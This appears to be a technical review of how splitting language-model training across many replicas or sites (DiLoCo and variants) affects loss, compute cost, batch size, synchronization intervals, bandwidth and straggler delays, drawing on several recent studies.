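With more replicas, the loss starts higher but falls faster as the model grows. Taken literally, the fits imply that eight replicas would match data-parallel training at about 10 billion parameters and reach a lower loss above that. This prediction is fragile because the exponents differ so little that rounding alone could put the crossover anywhere from 7 to 14 billion. The fit for four replicas also disagrees with actual runs. It implies equal loss at 4 billion parameters and a 0.4% lower loss for DiLoCo at 10 billion, but DiLoCo's loss was 0.3% higher at both sizes.

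### The runs at 4, 10 and 15 billion parameters

Charles and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens and the 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion. With two replicas, the loss was slightly lower than with data-parallel training, at 2.220 compared with 2.224 for the smaller model and 2.086 compared with 2.090 for the larger. With four replicas, the losses were 2.230 and 2.096, which are 0.27% and 0.29% higher than with data-parallel training. (The paper gives the 0.27% gap as 0.18%, which does not match the losses it reports.) The gap with four replicas was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, so it did not keep shrinking as the models grew.

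Tuning could explain this. The four-replica gap at these sizes is only 0.006 in loss, and the choice of settings can change the loss by more than that. Charles and colleagues predicted settings in two ways, with a separate fit for each number of replicas and with one joint fit for all of them. For DiLoCo with one replica, the two predictions gave losses that differed by 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.017 at 10 billion. For four replicas they differed by only 0.002, which suggests that bad settings for the four-replica runs are not the main cause. The data-parallel runs had only one set of predicted settings, which may have been good by chance.

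Measured against single-replica DiLoCo, the harm from splitting the work among four replicas also fell with model size, from 0.65% at 2.4 billion parameters to 0.50% at 4 billion and 0.48% at 10 billion. Over the same range, single-replica DiLoCo's advantage over data-parallel training fell from 0.4% to 0.2%. Either the data-parallel baseline was better tuned at the larger sizes or the outer step helps large models less. In both cases, four replicas do very little harm at 10 billion parameters, but without a run with eight, the more interesting part of the trend is untested.

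Thérien and colleagues tested more replicas and found a less regular trend. With 16 replicas, DiLoCo's gap was 5.3% at 150 million parameters, 3.4% at 914 million, 3.6% at 1.76 billion and 3.3% at 3.1 billion. MuLoCo's gap at the same sizes was 3.1%, 1.9%, 2.0% and 1.7%. With eight replicas, MuLoCo's gap was smallest at 416 million parameters (0.7%) and then rose steadily to 1.3% at 3.1 billion.

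They are unsure why their results differ from the steady improvement in the earlier study, but they list differences in tuning, training text and how they calculated the final loss as possible reasons. They tuned the outer learning rate and momentum only at 416 million parameters and reused the values at other sizes, which likely contributed to the difference. That is also the size at which MuLoCo did best with eight replicas.

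The largest models had 15 billion parameters and trained on 305 billion tokens, with settings extrapolated from the smaller models. The paper gives two sets of final losses for these runs.

| Method, 15B | Loss, main text | Gap | Loss, appendix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel AdamW | 1.887 | | 1.901 | |
| DiLoCo, M = 16 | 1.906 | +1.0% | 1.910 | +0.4% |
| Data-parallel Muon | 1.864 | | 1.875 | |
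| MuLoCo, M = 16 | 1.917 | +2.8% | 1.902 | +1.4% |

The two sets even differ on whether DiLoCo or MuLoCo did better with 16 replicas. Thérien and colleagues say they average the final loss over several evaluations to reduce noise, so perhaps only one set uses this average. In both sets, DiLoCo's gap is well below the 3.3% it had at 3.1 billion parameters. MuLoCo's gap is below its earlier 1.7% in one set and above it in the other.

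Benchmark scores also suggest that the larger models lost less. With 16 replicas, their average score over seven multiple-choice tests was 0.5 points lower than with data-parallel training for AdamW and 0.9 points lower for Muon. At 3.1 billion parameters, the average was 2.2 points lower for AdamW and 2.9 points lower for Muon.

However, a percentage gap in loss can shrink even if splitting the training does just as much harm. No model can predict text perfectly, so part of the loss is unavoidable, and this part makes up more of the total as models improve. Thérien and colleagues estimate it at 1.711 for their text. After subtracting it, the loss for DiLoCo with 16 replicas was 12% higher than for data-parallel training at 150 million parameters and 16% higher at 3.1 billion.

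The floor estimate of 1.711 is probably too high, because the 15-billion-parameter models did better than the fit predicted. With a floor of 1.4, DiLoCo's shortfall would be the same at both sizes, about 9.5%. The eight-replica trend in the study by Charles and colleagues depends less on the floor. The difference in loss fell from 0.136 at 35 million parameters to 0.025 at 2.4 billion, which is a relative improvement for any floor below about 2.06.

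### The best batch size

The best global batch B for DiLoCo depends on the size of the model as well as on the number of replicas. In the joint fit by Charles and colleagues, it follows

B ∝ N^0.47 × M^0.34

A model ten times as large therefore needs a batch about three times as large, whereas eight times as many replicas only double it. Dividing by M gives the best local batch:

B/M ∝ N^0.47 / M^0.66

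Under this rule, a developer who used eight times as many replicas could keep the same local batch size by making the model about 19 times as large. When Charles and colleagues fitted the rule without the 2.4-billion-parameter model, it predicted that model's best batch size to within about 20% on average.

The fit covers only one to eight replicas. Thérien and colleagues went up to 16, where the rule implies a best batch size 2.6 times that for one replica. With DiLoCo, the best batch size doubled at three model sizes, stayed the same at 1.76 billion parameters and quadrupled at 3.1 billion. They tried only batch sizes that differed by factors of two, so this is about as close a match as one could expect. With MuLoCo, the best batch size grew eightfold at 3.1 billion parameters.

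### Whether small experiments exaggerate the effect of replicas

In the 128-replica run by Horoi and colleagues, each replica saw only 4,096 tokens per step. A much larger run with a global batch of 63 million tokens, also split across 128 replicas, would give each replica about 490,000 tokens per step. That is 120 times as many, and almost as many as the whole global batch in the small experiment. If the harm comes from tiny local batches rather than from the number of replicas, the 16.5% gap in the small experiment is weak evidence of how the large run would perform.

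The experiment may also exaggerate the gap because Horoi and colleagues did not increase the global batch size as they added replicas. The rule above implies that the best global batch size for 128 replicas is about 2.6 times that for eight, although this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

A batch of 63 million tokens is large but not unreasonable. Thérien and colleagues define the critical batch size as the largest batch whose final loss is within 1% of the best. They found that it grows with the number of training tokens D, roughly as D^0.46 for data-parallel AdamW and D^0.92 for MuLoCo with one replica. Their 15-billion-parameter MuLoCo run with one replica used 16.8 million tokens per step, and its final loss was within about 1% of that of data-parallel Muon, which used a quarter of that batch. In the 15-billion-parameter runs with 16 replicas, each DiLoCo replica had about 262,000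 tokens per step and each MuLoCo replica about 524,000. Those runs show that the loss gap can be small when local batches are large, but they don't show whether it stays small with 128 replicas.

A strong objection to the local-batch argument is that large runs can use large batches partly because their gradients are noisier relative to the signal, so averaging over more text still helps. If a model needs 63 million tokens for a good gradient, 490,000 may be as inadequate for it as 4,096 were for the small model. In the earlier example with signs, the error depended on the full batch's signal-to-noise ratio and the number of replicas, and the number of tokens had no separate effect. A bigger local batch should therefore help only if it grows faster than the noise.

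Comparing the two kinds of 16-replica run in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* with its eight-replica run gives a small test of the argument. All the runs below trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, and the DiLoCo runs synchronized every 100 steps.

| Replicas (M) | Global batch, tokens | Local batch, tokens | Data-parallel perplexity | DiLoCo perplexity | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
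| 8 | 524,288 | 65,536 | 17.53 | 18.65 | 2.2% |
| 16 | 524,288 | 32,768 | 17.22 | 19.99 | 5.2% |
| 16 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 18.17 | 20.91 | 4.8% |

Doubling the number of replicas more than doubled the gap even when the local batch stayed the same. Halving the local batch as well added only 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the noise in the experiment, since the two data-parallel runs with the same global batch differ by 0.6% in loss. This is weak evidence against the local-batch argument. The larger global batch also halved the number of steps, leaving only 95 exchanges, and nobody retuned the learning rates for 16 replicas. Training stopped at about seven tokens per parameter, a third of the usual budget.

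A better experiment would vary the number of replicas and the local batch separately, with enough text for every run to take thousands of steps. For example, one could train a 178-million-parameter model with either eight or 128 replicas, giving each replica either 4,096 or 65,536 tokens per step. Horoi and colleagues have already run two of these four combinations, eight replicas with 65,536 tokens each and 128 replicas with 4,096 each, which have the same global batch.

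The most informative missing run is 128 replicas with 65,536 tokens each, a global batch of 8.4 million tokens. With the original budget of 3.55 billion tokens, it would last only 423 steps, or 14 rounds. Matching the original 6,775 steps would take 57 billion tokens. Extra training can change the gap by itself, so the other combinations would also have to be trained on 57 billion tokens. Each combination would need a tuned data-parallel run with the same global batch for comparison.

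If the gap with 128 replicas then fell close to the gap with eight, small local batches would be the main cause of the degradation. If it stayed several times as large, the main cause would be the number of replicas. Each run would take about as much compute as training a 700-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, which is within the range academic groups have managed.

### Longer synchronization intervals

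Horoi and colleagues tested four values of the synchronization interval H with eight replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, and retuned the learning rates and outer momentum for each value.

| H | Exchanges in the run | DiLoCo loss | DiLoCo gap | IsoLoCo loss | IsoLoCo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 226 | 2.950 | 2.4% | 2.889 | 0.3% |
| 60 | 113 | 2.957 | 2.6% | 2.907 | 0.9% |
| 120 | 56 | 2.976 | 3.3% | 2.944 | 2.2% |
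| 240 | 28 | 3.008 | 4.4% | 2.991 | 3.8% |

Doubling the synchronization interval H from 30 to 60 barely raises DiLoCo's loss. Each further doubling raises it by more than the last, and the same is true of doubling the number of replicas. IsoLoCo loses about half of its lead over DiLoCo by H = 120.

Charles and colleagues tried synchronization intervals (H) of 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps on models of several sizes. They retuned the outer learning rate each time but kept the inner learning rate and batch size that had worked best at H = 30. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst results, and above H = 1 the loss rose modestly with the interval. The poor results at H = 1 were probably due to the settings rather than to frequent communication, because Belilovsky and colleagues got good results at H = 1 after removing the outer momentum and retuning.

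Longer intervals raised the loss much more in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. With eight replicas and the 1.5-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 18.65 at H = 100 to 22.67 at H = 500 and 28.17 at H = 1,000. The corresponding loss gaps were 2.2%, 9.0% and 16.6%. The whole run had about 19,000 steps, so H = 1,000 allowed only 19 exchanges. The learning rates and outer momentum were the same at every interval, so tuning them for each one would probably give better results.

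The studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate long synchronization intervals (H) better. Charles and colleagues found that the loss rose less with H in larger models and concluded that developers can synchronize them less often. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite from runs with four and eight replicas. Raising H from 100 to 1,000 had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion.

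The first result is more convincing, because in the second comparison the training text changed along with the model size. The smallest model trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while the two larger ones trained on FineWeb. On WikiText, data-parallel training was not always better than DiLoCo, even at short intervals.

But the first result may be due more to the number of exchanges over the whole run than to model size. Charles and colleagues trained larger models on more text, and under their batch rule the number of steps grows roughly as N^0.53, where N is model size. A model ten times as large therefore trains for about 3.4 times as many steps and, at an interval of 300 steps, makes about 3.4 times as many exchanges. This would also help explain the bad results in runs with only 19 or 38 exchanges.

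Lengthening the synchronization interval, H, probably raises the loss more when the number of replicas, M, is larger. Charles and colleagues found that increasing H raised the loss less with one replica than with several, and in Woodworth and colleagues' bound, the drift error depends on the product of M and H. But nobody has published tuned runs that combine dozens of replicas with intervals of hundreds of steps.

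The measurements by Horoi and colleagues allow a rough guess at the gap for 64 replicas at H = 240, a setting that a network of many sites with slow links might well need. At H = 30, the gap for 64 replicas was 10.9%. At H = 240, it would be about 13% if the longer interval adds the same amount of loss as it did with eight replicas, or about 19% if it multiplies the extra loss from splitting by the same factor as it did with eight.

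### The outer learning rate

Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate rises with both the number of replicas and the synchronization interval. The increase with more replicas fits the sign example, where a larger outer step made up for the shrinking average. They were surprised that the best rate also rises with the interval, since replicas that have drifted further apart might seem to need smaller outer steps.

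They kept the outer momentum at 0.9 throughout, whereas Horoi and colleagues tuned it too. The table shows some of the best settings for standard DiLoCo. The last column gives the combined strength of the outer learning rate η and the momentum μ. If the pseudo-gradient stayed constant, the shared model would eventually move by this multiple of it each round.

| Replicas (M) | H | η | μ | η/(1 − μ) |
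|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7 |
| 16 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 128 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 8 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 120 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 8 | 240 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

With more replicas, the outer step becomes stronger. With longer intervals, η rises but the momentum falls, and their combined strength drops by almost half between H = 30 and H = 240. Longer intervals therefore call for less momentum. At μ = 0.9, the buffer retains about ten rounds of updates, which is 300 steps at H = 30 but 2,400 at H = 240, over a third of the run. Lowering μ to 0.7 at H = 240 shortens this to about 800 steps.

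Thérien and colleagues also found that the best values of both settings rise with the number of replicas. For DiLoCo, the best η rose from 0.6 with one replica to 1.0 with 16, and the best momentum μ rose from 0.8 to 0.9. For MuLoCo, the best μ rose from 0.6 to 0.9 over the same range.

Findings on the inner learning rate are less consistent. In the joint fit by Charles and colleagues, the best inner learning rate rises as M^0.29, so it would more than double between one replica and 16. For the 416-million-parameter DiLoCo model of Thérien and colleagues, the best value fell to a quarter over the same range. A developer adding replicas can expect to raise the outer learning rate but would have to search for the best inner one.

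### Training on more text

Developers often train on more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model with more training is cheaper to run than a large one. Charles and colleagues tested this overtraining at 80 and 320 tokens per parameter, four and 16 times the usual budget. They used Dolma, a larger text dataset, and compared data-parallel training with DiLoCo using one, two and four replicas, without retuning anything.

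The differences between methods were small compared with the effects of model size and extra text. DiLoCo with one replica performed slightly better than all the others at every budget. The runs with two and four replicas still performed well, even though they used much larger batches than the data-parallel runs.

Other experiments suggest that the gap narrows with longer training. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, the loss gap with eight replicas was 2.2% in a run of 10 billion tokens and 1.6% in a run of 30 billion. In the long runs of OpenDiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo, eight replicas ended about level with data-parallel training, which fits the same pattern.

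One reason may be that a small model approaches the best loss it can reach, so further training helps the data-parallel run very little and the split run can catch up. If so, the split run could still need much more training to reach the same loss, even when the loss gap is small. All these long runs used eight replicas or fewer, so they don't show whether extra text would close the much larger gaps at 64 or 128 replicas.

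## The loss expressed as extra compute

A percentage gap in loss is hard to judge because developers pay for compute, not loss. Two runs by Belilovsky and colleagues make it possible to express the gap as compute without fitting a curve. Their 512-million-parameter model, trained with AdamW on 64 replicas, finished with a loss of 2.881, about the same as the 2.880 their 178-million-parameter model reached with data-parallel AdamW.

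Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) takes this rule of thumb from earlier work. By this rule, the split run used about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ operations to process 10.25 billion tokens, and the smaller run used about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ to process 3.55 billion. The split run therefore took 8.3 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and its model takes almost three times as much compute to run.

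### From loss to compute

Splitting raised the loss by only 8.9% but wasted about seven-eighths of the compute. These figures differ so much because loss falls only as a small power of compute, L ∝ C^(−a). Between the two data-parallel AdamW runs, compute rose 8.3-fold and loss fell from 2.880 to 2.646, so a = ln(2.880/2.646) / ln(8.3) = 0.040. To lower the loss by 1%, a developer therefore needs about 1.01^(1/0.040) = 1.28 times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise notes that when the exponent is small, even a large increase in compute reduces the loss only modestly.

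The same slope converts any loss gap into an extra-compute factor F:

F = (L_split / L_DP)^(1/a)

Here L_split is the loss of the split run and L_DP is the loss of the data-parallel run. With eight replicas and AdamW, L_split/L_DP is 1.017. Since 1/a is about 25, F = 1.017^25, or about 1.5.

For the best available methods, the baseline is data-parallel SOAP. Its loss fell from 2.816 to 2.563 between the two model sizes, so a = 0.0445 and 1/a is about 22.5. The best split run uses SOAP up to 32 replicas and SPlus above that. With 64 replicas, the split run's loss is 1.032 times the baseline's, so F = 1.032^22.5, or about 2.05.

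| Replicas (M) | AdamW, split against data-parallel | Best split run against best data-parallel run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 8.4 | 2.05 |
| 96 | 16 | 2.4 |

The advantage of better optimizers is therefore larger when measured in compute than in loss. With 96 replicas, they cut the loss gap to about a third of AdamW's and the extra-compute factor from 16 to 2.4.

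These factors compare the split run with a smaller data-parallel run that reaches the same loss. A developer may instead want to know how much more compute the split run would need to match the original data-parallel run's loss. The two factors are the same only if both kinds of training improve equally fast with compute.

In these experiments, split training improved faster as models grew. With 64 replicas, AdamW's loss fell from 3.208 at 178 million parameters to 2.881 at 512 million, which gives a slope of 0.051 instead of 0.040. At that slope, the split run would need 5.3 times as much compute to catch up, rather than 8.4 times. For eight replicas, the multiple is about 1.5 either way. For the best methods at 64 replicas, it falls from 2.05 to 1.9. This calculation assumes that the split run keeps improving at the same rate beyond the largest model tested.

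### How uncertain the factors are

A line through two points always fits perfectly, so its error can't be estimated from the fit. The factor for AdamW at 64 replicas hardly depends on the slope, because the small data-parallel run has almost the same loss. The factors for 8, 16 and 32 replicas are interpolated between the two model sizes. The factor of 16 at 96 replicas is less reliable, because it is extrapolated to a data-parallel run smaller than any that Belilovsky and colleagues trained.

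The interpolated factors also depend on the curve assumed between the two points. Loss cannot fall to zero, and a curve that levels off towards a minimum is flatter at the larger model size than a pure power law. If the minimum were 1.7, for example, the AdamW factors at 8, 16 and 32 replicas would be 1.6, 2.2 and 3.7, so the choice of curve makes little difference.

Differences in tuning matter more. Horoi and colleagues trained models of the same two sizes and got data-parallel losses of 2.881 and 2.633, which give a slope of 0.0425. Combined with their own DiLoCo losses, this slope gives compute factors of 1.45, 1.9, 3.2 and 7.2 at 8, 16, 32 and 64 replicas. Belilovsky and colleagues found in a separate test with 64 replicas that giving Adam a longer memory lowered the loss from 2.884 to 2.849, which reduces the factor from 8.6 to 6.3. A reasonable range for AdamW at 64 replicas is therefore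 six to nine.

The factors for the best methods are so small that slight errors in the loss matter. With eight replicas, an error of 0.005 in either loss would change the factor from 1.15 to about 1.10 or 1.20. If better tuning lowered the loss of data-parallel SOAP by 0.5% at both model sizes, as it did for AdamW at the larger size, the factor would rise from 1.15 to about 1.3 at eight replicas and from 2.4 to 2.6 at 96.

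### The factor at larger model sizes

A developer needs to check the slope of 0.040 before applying it to other models, because the slope changes with model size and training text. Thérien and colleagues tested this by fitting curves to models of up to 1.76 billion parameters and then predicting the losses of larger ones. At 3.1 billion parameters, a pure power law missed the losses by about 5.6% on average, equivalent at that size to a threefold error in compute. Adding a minimum loss to the power law reduced the average error to 1.1%. At 15 billion parameters, the errors were about 16% without a minimum and between 5% and 6% with one.

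The slope of their data-parallel AdamW losses flattens as models grow. Each slope in the table is measured from the next smaller model, starting with the step from 150 million to 416 million parameters. The last column uses that slope to convert the loss gap for DiLoCo with 16 replicas into extra compute.

| Parameters | Slope a | Loss gap, M = 16 | Extra-compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416M | 0.081 | 4.7% | 1.8 |
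| 914M | 0.060 | 3.4% | 1.8 |
| 1.76B | 0.056 | 3.6% | 1.9 |
| 3.1B | 0.050 | 3.3% | 1.9 |
| 15B | about 0.04 | 0.4% to 1.0% | 1.1 to 1.3 |

Between 416 million and 3.1 billion parameters, the loss gap shrank by almost a third, but the extra-compute factor did not fall, because each percent of loss takes more compute to recover in a larger model. With Muon as the inner optimizer, the factor also stayed the same, at about 1.4 for both sizes.

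The factor fell only at 15 billion parameters. Thérien and colleagues did not tune those runs, so the drop could be partly due to the settings, and they report two sets of final losses for the runs. The drop is still the best evidence that 16 sites might waste little compute on a large model.

The results of Charles and colleagues are more encouraging at moderate model sizes. With eight replicas, their loss gaps convert to a compute factor of about 1.6 at 180 million parameters, 1.4 at 550 million and 1.3 at 2.4 billion. These conversions also use the slope from the next smaller model. The factor fell because the loss gap shrank quickly enough to outweigh the flatter slope.

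*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that eight replicas matched data-parallel training on benchmark tasks for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained on 26, 72 and 141 billion tokens. Two mixture-of-experts models that used 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token also performed comparably. These results make a large penalty at eight sites unlikely, but they cannot rule out a need for 1.2 or 1.3 times the compute. At a slope of 0.045, a compute factor of 1.25 corresponds to a 1% loss gap, which is easy to miss in benchmark scores.

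### Estimates for thousands of sites

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the penalty for much larger networks in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Using the results of Charles and colleagues, it estimated that going from one node to eight requires 1.5 times as much compute. It added that, "naively", 10,000 nodes would need about 6 times as much compute as centralized training. It considered this penalty significant, but thought developers could make up for it by training longer or using larger clusters.

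The starting figure is reasonable. The rise in loss from one replica to eight is equivalent to a factor of 1.5 in compute for the 550-million-parameter model of Charles and colleagues, and about 1.35 for their 2.4-billion-parameter model.

The figure for 10,000 nodes requires the further assumption that every doubling of the number of nodes multiplies the compute by the same factor. Going from one node to eight takes three doublings, so each doubling multiplies the compute by 1.5^(1/3), or 1.145. Going from one to 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings, and 1.145^13.3 is about 6.

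The simple formula that Charles and colleagues fitted makes the same assumption. In it, loss is proportional to N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116. They trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows as N², and loss falls as C^(−0.049). To cancel the effect of M, compute has to grow as

F = M^(0.0116/0.049) ≈ M^0.236

Each doubling of the number of replicas then multiplies the compute needed by 1.18. The formula gives a factor of 1.6 at eight replicas and about 9 at 10,000, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

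Each measured doubling of the number of replicas multiplies the extra-compute factor by more than the one before. For AdamW, the multiplier is 1.4 from 8 to 16 replicas, 1.7 from 16 to 32, and 2.3 from 32 to 64. For the best methods, the multipliers for the same doublings are 1.18, 1.19 and 1.27.

At 64 replicas, Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of 2.25, compared with 8.4 for AdamW. The rule's factor is close to the 2.05 for the best methods, but theirs is much lower at eight replicas and rises faster.

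The mismatch is larger at 128 replicas, where Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of 2.6 and the simple formula gives 3.1. In the experiment by Horoi and colleagues, the loss of the 178-million-parameter model was 16.9% higher with 128 replicas than with one. Converting that rise to extra compute gives a factor of 40 with their own slope and 50 with the slope of Belilovsky and colleagues. Both slopes come from larger models, though, and loss probably falls faster with compute at smaller sizes. The data-parallel losses of Charles and colleagues give a slope of 0.051 between 90 and 180 million parameters, which lowers the factor to about 21, still about seven times the simple formula's result.

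### Why a better fit does not solve the problem

Charles and colleagues' better-fitting formula is L ≈ A × N^(α + βM) + C, where C is a constant minimum loss, not compute. Its average error on the 2.4-billion-parameter results left out of the fit was 0.25%, compared with 0.44% for the simple formula. These errors correspond to about 5% and 9% of compute, so both formulas work well within the range of the data.

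However, this test covered a new model size with the same one to eight replicas, so it did not check predictions for more replicas. The better formula extrapolates poorly to more replicas because M is in the exponent, so the part of the loss above C grows exponentially with M.

For the 550-million-parameter model, the formula's predictions soon become implausible as replicas are added. Suppose C is zero and the other constants are set to match the measured losses, 2.645 with one replica and 2.698 with eight. The formula then predicts a loss of 3.79 at 128 replicas, 43% higher than with one. At about 480 replicas, the predicted loss exceeds 10.4, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 32,768 tokens in the vocabulary. A positive C lowers the number of replicas at which this happens. The formula also implies that larger models have higher loss than smaller ones once βM exceeds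 the absolute value of α, which is negative.

The results for the best methods go up to 96 replicas, but extrapolating from them gives no firmer answer. Each further doubling of the number of replicas might multiply the compute needed by 1.28, the rate between 64 and 96 replicas. Alternatively, the logarithm of the loss ratio might keep growing as M^0.54, as it did between 32 and 96. The table compares these two extrapolations with the constant-cost estimates.

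| Assumption | M = 128 | M = 1,000 | M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's constant cost per doubling | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Simple formula of Charles and colleagues | 3.1 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Best methods, constant cost per doubling above 96 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 12 |
| Best methods, loss ratio keeps growing as M^0.54 | 2.7 | 21 | about 33,000 |

The last two rows use the same measurements and differ by only 4% at 128 replicas, but by a factor of more than 2,000 at 10,000 replicas. An experiment at 128 replicas could not distinguish them, because a 4% difference there corresponds to about 0.2% in loss. The first two rows describe AdamW, and the measurements at 64 and 128 replicas already contradict them for small models.

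Researchers also could not measure the penalty for thousands of sites by running the same small models with that many replicas, because the smaller model's batch of 256 sequences can be split among at most 256 replicas. With 10,000 replicas and one sequence of 2,048 tokens each, the global batch would be about 20 million tokens. Using such a batch well would require a much larger model and far more text, and both change the penalty. It is also unknown how much of the penalty comes from small local batches rather than from the number of replicas. A useful estimate for thousands of sites would need tuned runs with several hundred replicas at more than one model size, and none of these studies goes beyond 128 replicas.

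## Links, slow sites and failures as sites are added

Splitting a training run across sites can slow it down as well as make the model worse. After each round, the sites have to exchange updates over slow links, wait for the slowest site and deal with sites that have failed. If the total number of chips is fixed, the traffic per site barely depends on the number of sites M. The wait gets longer as M rises, unless the method can continue without some of the sites.

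### Traffic per site

Sites can average their updates with a ring all-reduce, in which each site passes data to the next one in a ring. Each site cuts its update into M equal pieces. In M − 1 steps, the pieces travel round the ring and each site adds its own values, until every site holds the finished sum of one piece. In another M − 1 steps, the finished pieces travel round to everyone. Each piece is 1/M of the model's size, so every site sends

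2(M − 1)/M × model size

Traffic per replica is 1.5 times the model's size with four sites and 1.97 times with 64, and it never reaches 2 times. Thérien and colleagues note that no other way of averaging uncompressed updates needs less traffic per replica.

The number of steps, 2(M − 1), grows with M, and each step must wait for the previous one. The table shows the effect for a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each (160 gigabits), a link of 10 gigabits per second at every site, and a delay of 50 milliseconds per message.

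| | M = 4 | M = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Data each site sends | 240 gigabits | 315 gigabits |
| Time to send it | 24.0 s | 31.5 s |
| Steps in sequence | 6 | 126 |
| Added delay | 0.3 s | 6.3 s |
| Total | 24.3 s | 37.8 s |

Charles and colleagues assume 0.8 seconds per step for a model of this size, so 100 inner steps take 80 seconds. If the chips stop during the exchange, they are busy 77% of the time with four sites and 68% of the time with 64 sites.

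The cost of the links grows much faster than the time. With 64 sites, each site has a sixteenth as many chips as it would with four, but it needs an equally fast link. The total data sent per round rises from about 1 terabit with four sites to 20 terabits with 64.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives bandwidth estimates that follow the same formula. For a model of 5 billion parameters with one-second steps, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time takes 1.7 gigabits per second with two data centres and 3.0 with eight. Going from eight to 64 would raise the requirement by only about 12%.

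Real exchanges can take far longer than the formula suggests. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model across supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. The model's update is only about 11 gigabits. In a test with two replicas at the Finnish machine, exchanging updates and saving the model still took about 110 seconds per round, regardless of the number of inner steps. That was 32% of the time at H = 100 and 3% at H = 2,000.

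Dedicated fibre removes most of the sending time. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated long-distance optical links and found that one wavelength over 1,000 km carries 52 billion 16-bit values per second. At that speed, each of the 64 sites in the example would send its data in 0.4 seconds, and the 6.3 seconds of message delays would make up nearly all of the exchange time.

### Compressing the updates

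Developers can also send less data, commonly through top-k sparsification, which sends only the largest entries of each update, but this method works worse as sites are added. Different replicas keep different entries, so the sites can't add the lists together entry by entry as they pass them along. Instead, every site has to receive every other site's list, an operation called an all-gather, whose traffic grows in proportion to M − 1.

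Suppose each site in the example keeps 1% of the entries and uses six bytes for each, two for the value and four for its position. Each site's list is then 4.8 gigabits. With four sites, each site receives 14.4 gigabits, which takes 1.4 seconds instead of 24. With 64 sites, it receives 302 gigabits, almost as much as with the uncompressed ring all-reduce. Above about 67 sites, the sparse exchange takes more traffic than the full one.

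Quantization, which stores each value in fewer bits, keeps its advantage at any M. Using four bits per value instead of 16 would cut the sending time with 64 sites from 31.5 to 7.9 seconds. In an ordinary ring, each site would have to round the running sum again before passing it on, so errors would build up as M rises. Thérien and colleagues avoid this by sending each piece directly to the site that adds it up, which takes the same bandwidth but needs only two roundings. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that, with eight replicas, four-bit updates raised the loss by only 0.09%, while two-bit updates raised it by 32%.

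### Training during the exchange

The exchange adds no time if the chips can keep training until it finishes. In the example, it would finish within 80 seconds of computation with either four or 64 sites. But each replica then has to start its next round before it receives the result of the last one.

*LACCO* compares three ways to keep training while updates are in transit. Delayed DiLoCo applies each averaged update one round late. Eager DiLoCo also uses the late average, but each replica replaces its own old update in that average with its newest one. LACCO keeps two versions of the shared model and trains one while the updates for the other are in transit. The table shows their final losses for the 134-million-parameter model alongside the earlier DiLoCo results, in which training stopped during the exchange.

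| Replicas (M) | DiLoCo | LACCO | Eager DiLoCo | Delayed DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.941 | 2.953 | 2.946 | 3.027 |
| 4 | 2.961 | 2.988 | 3.020 | 3.117 |
| 8 | 3.029 | 3.054 | 3.183 | 3.209 |
| 16 | 3.143 | 3.154 | 3.445 | 3.353 |

Eager DiLoCo works well with two replicas, because half of each update is new. With 16, only a sixteenth is new, and each replica applies a slightly different update, so the replicas drift apart and Eager DiLoCo's loss is 9.6% higher than DiLoCo's. LACCO gives every replica the same update, and its loss stays within 1% of DiLoCo's throughout.

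With four replicas of a 500-million-parameter model and links of 0.5 gigabits per second, LACCO cut a round from 101 to 54 seconds. At 5 gigabits per second, it saved only about 4 of 57 seconds because there was little waiting to remove.

### Waiting for the slowest site

In a synchronous method, each round takes as long as its slowest site. Adding sites makes it more likely that at least one is slow.

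Suppose each site's time per round is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 80 seconds and a standard deviation of 4 seconds. The expected time of the slowest site then rises only slowly with the number of sites, M. Rare stalls matter more. If each site has an independent 1% chance per round of stalling for two minutes, the chance that at least one stalls is 1 − 0.99^M.

| Sites (M) | Extra time from ordinary variation | Chance of at least one stall | Average delay from stalls |
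|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 s | 4% | 5 s |
| 8 | 5.7 s | 8% | 9 s |
| 16 | 7.1 s | 15% | 18 s |
| 64 | 9.4 s | 47% | 57 s |

This calculation assumes that a small site stalls as often as a large one, which is reasonable for power cuts, maintenance and broken links. But a site with a sixteenth of the chips should have about a sixteenth of the chip failures. If chip failures cause most of the stalls, dividing the same chips among more sites does not make a stall more likely.

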